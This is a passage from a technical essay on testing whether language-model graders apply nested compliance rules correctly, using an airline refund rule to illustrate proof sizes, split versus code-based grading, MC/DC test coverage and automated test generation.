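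The saving can be considerable in a large formula. In a balanced tree of two-input operators whose levels alternate between AND and OR, proving an OR true requires one true input, and proving an AND true requires two. Going down the tree, the number of values to prove therefore doubles at each AND level and stays the same at each OR level. A tree with n leaves has log₂ n levels, about half of them ANDs, so the justification contains about 2^(½ log₂ n) = √n leaf values, or 32 for a tree with 1,024 leaves. Proving the formula false also requires about √n values, because the two operators swap roles.

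Proving that a flat checklist of 20 items was violated requires only one item's value, but proving compliance requires all 20. If each of a formula's n leaves occurs only once, the largest number of leaf values that a proof of "true" can require, multiplied by the largest number that a proof of "false" can require, is at least n, so the two proofs cannot both be very short. This product is 20 × 1 for the checklist and 32 × 32 for the balanced tree.

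To prove the outcome of an exception chain, an auditor needs to check about half of the conditions down to the first false one. In the airline's longer rule, which adds exceptions for same-day rebooking and late arrival, a flexible fare and a cancellation without rebooking prove that the refund was due, so the auditor doesn't need to check whether the passenger had flown a leg.

Two graders who disagree can find out why without comparing all their answers. They start at the top of the tree, where their values differ. If both applied the operator correctly, they must also differ on at least one of its inputs, so they move to that input and repeat. Each step descends one level, so a balanced binary tree with 1,024 leaves takes ten steps to reach a disputed leaf. In the refund case, the graders disagree on the top OR, then on the AND, then on the inner OR, and arrive at m after three steps.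 A third person then has to decide only whether the passenger's document counts as a doctor's letter. If the graders agree on all the inputs to an operator but not on its result, one of them has combined the answers wrongly or is using a different formula.

In a long chain, the graders can find the dispute faster by comparing their values in the middle than by going down one level at a time. If the values differ there, the dispute lies further down, and if they agree, it lies above. Repeating this takes about ten comparisons for a chain of 1,000 conditions. The procedure is much like the game between the Pebbler and the Challenger.

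If all of one grader's answers are correct, the third person will always agree with that grader about the leaf. If both graders have made mistakes, the decision reveals only one mistake, and the grader overruled on that leaf may still be right about the verdict.

### When the formula or the leaves are wrong

Code can combine leaf answers exactly, but it doesn't correct a wrong leaf answer or a wrong formula. This is a serious objection to split and fully coded grading, because wrong formulas are common. Yu and colleagues' compiler had to repair or reject 37 percent of the rules that a model extracted from the airline policy, and 13 percent of those from a shop's policy, because of structural defects. In one rule, "authenticate the user before any action" became a ban on all actions by unauthenticated users, including the lookups that authenticate them, which would have blocked every conversation.

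Simple checks could find those defects, but others look sensible. Kang and colleagues compared their generated checklists with the airline policy by hand and found that 34 of the 43 requirements appeared exactly, eight appeared partially or too strictly, and one was missing. The checklists also gave gold members in business class three free bags instead of four, an error that a strict grader would apply to every such customer. Kang and colleagues therefore argue for giving the judge the original policy at every decision.

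Separating the steps makes errors easier to locate. If the code works and the verdict is wrong, at least one leaf answer or the formula must be wrong. The auditor checks the leaf answers against the log, and if they are all correct, the fault is in the formula. Correcting the formula once fixes that error in every future case. When a grader gives only an overall verdict, a wrong verdict doesn't show which step failed, and rewording the prompt may move the error somewhere else.

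Software can do some of the searching. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules on recorded conversations in which the agent had completed its task without them. One rule would have refused 95.9 percent of the calls it covered, which revealed a problem with the rule before it affected any customer.

A solver can also identify the provisions involved in a contradiction. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested this with their 50 appeals about food assistance in California. They paired each case with a copy that reversed the outcome but kept the county's explanation. In one case, a San Diego man had lost his benefits because his monthly income of $2,678.41 exceeded the limit. In the reversed copy, the same excess income made him eligible. The solver detected the contradiction and identified the provision on the income limit.

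It detected all the contradictions in four of the five categories and 90 percent in the fifth, student status. It was less accurate at naming the expected provision, with F1 scores ranging from 51 for income to 83 for citizenship, partly because several sets of provisions can explain the same contradiction. The test was also easy, since each case rested on a single provision and a reversed outcome is a blatant contradiction. The same model had encoded both the law and the county's explanation, so if it misread both in the same way, the solver would find them consistent.

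The reply is therefore only a partial answer. An auditor can trace an error once someone has noticed a wrong verdict, but a plausible mistake such as the missing free bag can go unnoticed for a long time.

### Matching the procedure to the rule

An overall verdict suits questions that a formula can't settle, such as whether an agent's apology was adequate. It may also be good enough for a first look at short rules with few leaf checks, if a person reviews the doubtful cases.

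Written-out evaluation makes sense when the rule changes from one log to the next, so that preparing a formula for each would take longer than the grading. The model can write its own formula along with the leaf answers, and code can recompute the result. This catches mistakes in combining the answers but not mistakes in the formula itself, such as a misread "unless".

When the same rule applies to many cases, preparing the formula is soon worth the effort. Split grading is then the better choice if the leaf checks require reading a conversation, and more so as the rule grows. Code easily handles branching exceptions, totals, changing statuses and clauses that cite one another, whatever their circuit class. For a short flat conjunction, the main benefit of split grading is a record of the leaf answers. Fully coded grading suits rules such as an income limit, which depend on dates, amounts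 or statuses in trustworthy records.

Most real policies mix these kinds of leaf checks, and a grader can choose a procedure for each leaf separately. In the refund rule, the airline's database can supply the booking time, the fare, the flown leg and the cancellation, so only the medical reason needs judgement. Code can evaluate the formula with m marked as unknown and call the model only if the result is also unknown. Of the 16 possible combinations of the other four answers, only h = 0, f = 1, u = 1 and c = 0 leaves the result unknown. If the database is accurate and the model still misjudges m 5 percent of the time, the verdict for that passenger is wrong 5 percent of the time with or without the letter. When the model judged all five answers, the error rates were 8.8 and 17.9 percent.

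## Testing whether a grader follows the rule's structure

After choosing a grading procedure, one has to test whether it applies the rule as written. Measuring accuracy on randomly drawn cases is not enough for nested rules, because bad graders can also score well.

The flexible-fare refund rule is h OR (f AND (NOT u OR c OR m)). Its leaf checks are a recent booking (h), a flexible fare (f), a flown leg (u), a cancellation by the airline (c) and a documented medical reason (m), which gives 32 patterns of answers. A refund is permitted in all 16 patterns with a recent booking, and in seven of the eight with a flexible fare but no recent booking. A grader that always answers "permitted" is therefore right on 23 of the 32 patterns, or 71.9 percent.

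A grader that skips the second exception evaluates h OR (f AND NOT u). It is wrong only when the booking is old, the fare is flexible, the passenger has flown a leg and at least one excuse applies. Three of the 32 patterns meet these conditions, so the grader scores 29 out of 32, or 90.6 percent. If all patterns are equally likely, ten random cases have a 37 percent chance of including none of the three. A 95 percent chance of including at least one takes 31 random cases, and a single wrong answer among 31 could easily be mistaken for a random error.

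### One case for each leaf

Engineers test flight software using a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the criterion. The tests must make each condition and the overall outcome both true and false, and show that each condition independently affects the outcome. In the strictest version, each condition, or leaf, needs a pair of cases that differ only in that condition and have opposite outcomes, so that the leaf is critical in that pair.

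MC/DC catches structural errors mainly because of its independence requirement. For A OR B, the two cases "both true" and "both false" give each condition and the outcome both values, but a program that returns just A, just B, or A AND B would also pass them. MC/DC instead uses "only A true", "only B true" and "neither true", and each of those three programs fails at least one of these cases.

Testing every combination of n conditions takes 2^n cases, while MC/DC generally takes at least n + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues report expressions with more than 36 conditions in real aircraft software. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, but MC/DC could need as few as 37 cases. NASA's *SWE-219* requires full MC/DC for safety-critical software unless the agency approves an exception. NASA also advises engineers to rewrite requirements without combined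 conditions where they can.

Six cases are enough for the refund rule. Each code gives the values of h, f, u, c and m in that order.

| Case | Situation | Correct answer | Tests | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01100 | Flexible fare, one leg flown, no excuse | refuse | (baseline) | |
| 11100 | The same, but booked within 24 hours | permit | h | 01100 |
| 01000 | The same as the baseline, but no leg flown | permit | u | 01100 |
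| 01110 | The same as the baseline, but the airline cancelled | permit | c | 01100 |
| 01101 | The same as the baseline, but with a medical reason | permit | m | 01100 |
| 00000 | Inflexible fare, no leg flown, no excuse | refuse | f | 01000 |

The grader that skips the second exception wrongly refuses 01110 and 01101. If it omitted only one of the excuses, it would fail only one of these cases, which would identify the missing excuse. A grader that always permits fails 01100 and 00000. Both graders get four of the six cases right, so the total score doesn't distinguish them. A grader should pass only if it gets all six right.

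The set also catches reversed exceptions. *RuleWeaver* (2026), a benchmark of generated rule problems, describes a model that found the relevant fact but applied an exception backwards, and so concluded that unpaid fees would earn no interest. A grader that reversed the flown-leg exception would refuse 01000 and permit 01100.

*An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases* (Lee, 2025) gives a procedure that builds the n + 1 cases directly, without listing all 2^n combinations. It works for formulas that use each condition only once. Lee cites a survey of avionics software in which all but 70 of 20,256 decisions had this form. The formula (A AND B) OR (A AND C) does not, because A appears twice and one A can't change while the other stays fixed. Rewriting it as A AND (B OR C) solves the problem, but some rules can't be rewritten to use each condition only once.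 A looser version of MC/DC lets other conditions change between the two cases, as long as the tested condition is critical in both.

### Misreadings that pass all six cases

MC/DC shows that each leaf matters somewhere, but not that the grader uses the right formula. Suppose a grader treats a cancellation or a medical reason as sufficient even for an inflexible fare. Its formula is h OR (f AND NOT u) OR c OR m, which gives the right answer in all six test cases but the wrong one in six of the 32 patterns. Another grader might accept a recent booking only if the fare is flexible, using f AND (h OR NOT u OR c OR m). It also passes all six test cases but is wrong in eight patterns.

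Two more cases identify these graders. In 00011, the booking is not recent, the fare is inflexible and the passenger has flown no legs, but both excuses apply. The answer should be "refuse". In 10100, the booking is recent, the fare is inflexible, the passenger has flown a leg and neither excuse applies. The answer should be "permit".

These eight cases give a much stronger guarantee if the grader never counts a recent booking, a flexible fare, a cancellation or a medical reason against the passenger, and never counts a flown leg in the passenger's favour. If such a grader gets all eight right, it will also get every other case right, because every pattern that deserves a refund is at least as favourable to the passenger as 10100, 01000, 01110 or 01101, and every pattern that deserves a refusal is at least as unfavourable as 01100 or 00011.

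The tester can find these decisive cases for other rules from the short justifications that an auditor would use. For each minimal set of leaf values that proves "permitted", the tester sets all the other leaves against the passenger, and for each minimal set that proves "refused", the tester sets them in the passenger's favour. Some rules have too many of these sets to test them all. The bank's rule about ten pairs of documents has 1,024 for "permitted" alone, so the tester has to settle for MC/DC or a sample there.

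The expected answers should come from the policy and its author. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that tests written from a program's code can't reveal a requirement that the programmer left out, and tests written from a rule formula have the same limitation. For instance, the expected answer to 11100 depends on whether the flown-leg exception applies to recent bookings, which the policy's wording leaves open. Cao suggests asking four questions about each clause before settling on any answers: whether it covers the situation, whether it deals with the edge cases, whether it's clear how it combines with other clauses, and whether it relies on an unstated assumption.

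### Separating combination errors from other errors

When a grader reads a log and fails 01110, it may have skipped the exception or overlooked the cancellation notice. Running each case in three versions helps tell these errors apart.

| Facts | Rule | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | Prose | Finding the facts, reading the rule, combining the answers |
| List of correct leaf answers | Prose | Reading the rule, combining the answers |
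| List of correct leaf answers | Formula with parentheses | Combining the answers |

If errors disappear from one version to the next, the step the tester removed was causing them. Errors that remain in the last version are combination errors, except for slips in copying the list.

The middle version is worth the extra runs because models can misplace exceptions they have noticed. Chen and colleagues scored how well models linked each exception in a legal provision to the right words in the text. GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 on provisions without exceptions, 0.18 on those with one level and 0.07 on those with exceptions to exceptions. Some models drew a plausible hierarchy of exceptions but attached its parts to the wrong passages.

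To measure the effect of depth, the tester has to keep the number of leaf checks fixed. The next table shows four arrangements of eight leaf checks and, for each, the score of a grader that answers "no" to everything, assuming all patterns of leaf answers are equally likely.

| Nesting depth | Formula | Score for always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 AND x2 AND ... AND x8 | 99.6% |
| 2 | (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4) AND (x5 OR x6) AND (x7 OR x8) | 68.4% |
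| 3 | ((x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4)) AND ((x5 AND x6) OR (x7 AND x8)) | 80.9% |
| 7 | x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND (x4 OR (x5 AND (x6 OR (x7 AND x8)))))) | 66.8% |

This grader's accuracy falls by 33 points between depth 1 and depth 7, although it never uses the rule. If each depth had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, its accuracy would be 50 percent at every depth.

The tester should keep the text length fixed too. Any formula with eight leaves needs seven two-input operators, so the tester can write each version as seven numbered clauses, such as "Clause 3 holds if condition 5 and clause 4 both hold". The text is then about the same length at every depth.

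To compare a 15-condition exception chain with a branching tree, MC/DC needs 16 cases for each. In the chain's first case no condition holds, in the second only the first condition holds, in the third only the first two hold, and so on up to all 15. Each step changes one condition and reverses the answer, so there are eight "yes" and eight "no" cases. A grader that stops reading after the second condition gets only nine of these 16 right, although it would score about 92 percent on random patterns. The same construction gives the tree five "yes" and 11 "no" cases, so the tester should add six more "yes" cases or give the two answers equal total weight.

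The wording of a condition can also suggest an answer. A model may grant a sick passenger a refund because that seems fair, and so get 01101 right without following the exception. To test for this, the tester can replace the medical reason with a neutral condition, such as a booking code that ends in 7, or write a rule in which a medical reason blocks the refund. The formula keeps its shape, so a change in accuracy must come from the words. The tester should try several sets of names, since Simpson and colleagues cite work by Mirzadeh and others in which renaming alone lowered models' accuracy on arithmetic problems.

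### How many runs are enough

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single run of each case isn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, failed all 70 trials when Simpson and colleagues retested it on seven spacecraft scenarios. If its chance of success were p, 70 independent trials would all fail with probability (1 − p)^70. This equals 5 percent when p is 4.19 percent, so a higher success rate is ruled out at the 95 percent confidence level. When all n trials fail, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

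That bound applies to the average over the seven scenarios. For any single scenario, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to a grader that makes no mistakes. It takes 59 correct answers in a row to show that the error rate on a case is below 5 percent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 percent. The tester should report each case separately, because a grader that is always right on seven cases and fails the eighth half the time still scores 94 percent overall. Repeating the same cases also doesn't test the grader on new ones, so some of the runs are better used on new wordings and new facts.

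The tester should rerun the set after every announced update, after any change to the prompt or reasoning setting, and at regular intervals in between, because a model can change without a new name. Eight cases with ten runs each take only 80 calls.

### Generating the cases automatically

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates compliance tests from a written manual and a list of the software tools an agent can use. A language model picks out related passages and invents a task with definite facts, such as a request for a monitor that is in stock. The model then writes checks on the agent's actions, for example that it must look up the inventory and must not create a purchase order.

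Because these checks may be wrong, the model separately writes a description of the procedure, which lists what must be true before the agent can use each tool and what changes afterwards. A solver then compares the checks with this description in both directions. It first looks for a sequence of actions that passes all the checks but breaks the described procedure. In one early version, the checks required the agent to look up the inventory and to assign a warehouse worker, but didn't specify the order. The solver found a sequence in which the agent assigned the worker first, and the system added the missing check.

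Next, for each check, the solver looks for a sequence that follows the procedure and fails only that check. Such a sequence suggests that the check is too strict. (MC/DC requires the same sort of case for a flat conjunction, where exactly one item fails.) After each search, the language model judges which side is at fault and proposes a correction.

Anand and colleagues used GPT-5.4, with at most five rounds of corrections, to generate 703 tasks in six domains, and kept 285. The longest manual had 16,644 words. Because the same model wrote both texts, the same misreading could appear in both. The researchers inspected all the tasks that passed and found no such case, although they removed 12 for other reasons. The solver considered only sequences of up to 16 actions, and the checks cover only tool use, so they can't verify what the agent told the customer.

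The researchers tested six models as agents on the tasks, and none came close to full compliance. In 76 percent of the 10,895 failed checks, the agent left out an action that was either required in itself or had to come before or after another action.

These tests could also be used to test graders, because code can apply the checks to any recorded sequence and give a verdict to compare with the grader's. But they don't test nesting thoroughly as they stand. Each task fixes the facts before the model writes the checks, so most of the manual's exceptions are already resolved, leaving a short list that averages three to six checks. The system also chooses the passages it has used least, which covers the manual's paragraphs but doesn't make each leaf critical. A tester could fix this by taking the facts from an MC/DC set.

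Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, extract rules from laws and security standards, then write versions of the same task with increasing pressure, such as an urgent demand from a chief executive. Urgency and rank don't change the rule formula unless the rule mentions them, so a grader's verdict on the same actions should stay the same across versions.

Language models are less suited to choosing the patterns of leaf answers. In *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), six models wrote tests for 25 requirements. On average, the tests covered 78.9 percent of possible decision outcomes but achieved only 43.9 percent MC/DC coverage. The models included ChatGPT-3.5, so current ones may do better, but a short program can find the patterns exactly because even 20 leaf checks have only about a million possible patterns.

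A program can also correct the tests a model writes. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model proposes requests that a policy should allow or refuse. If a request meant to be refused meets all the conditions for access, code changes the request so that it fails exactly one.

The program should also reject cases that contradict themselves. Mao and Chen keep a table of incompatible requirements so their generator never requires text to be both all uppercase and all lowercase. For the refund rule, case 11100 needs a passenger who booked within the last 24 hours and has already flown a leg. A model asked to write that log might date the flight two days before the booking, so someone has to check the log's dates before using it.
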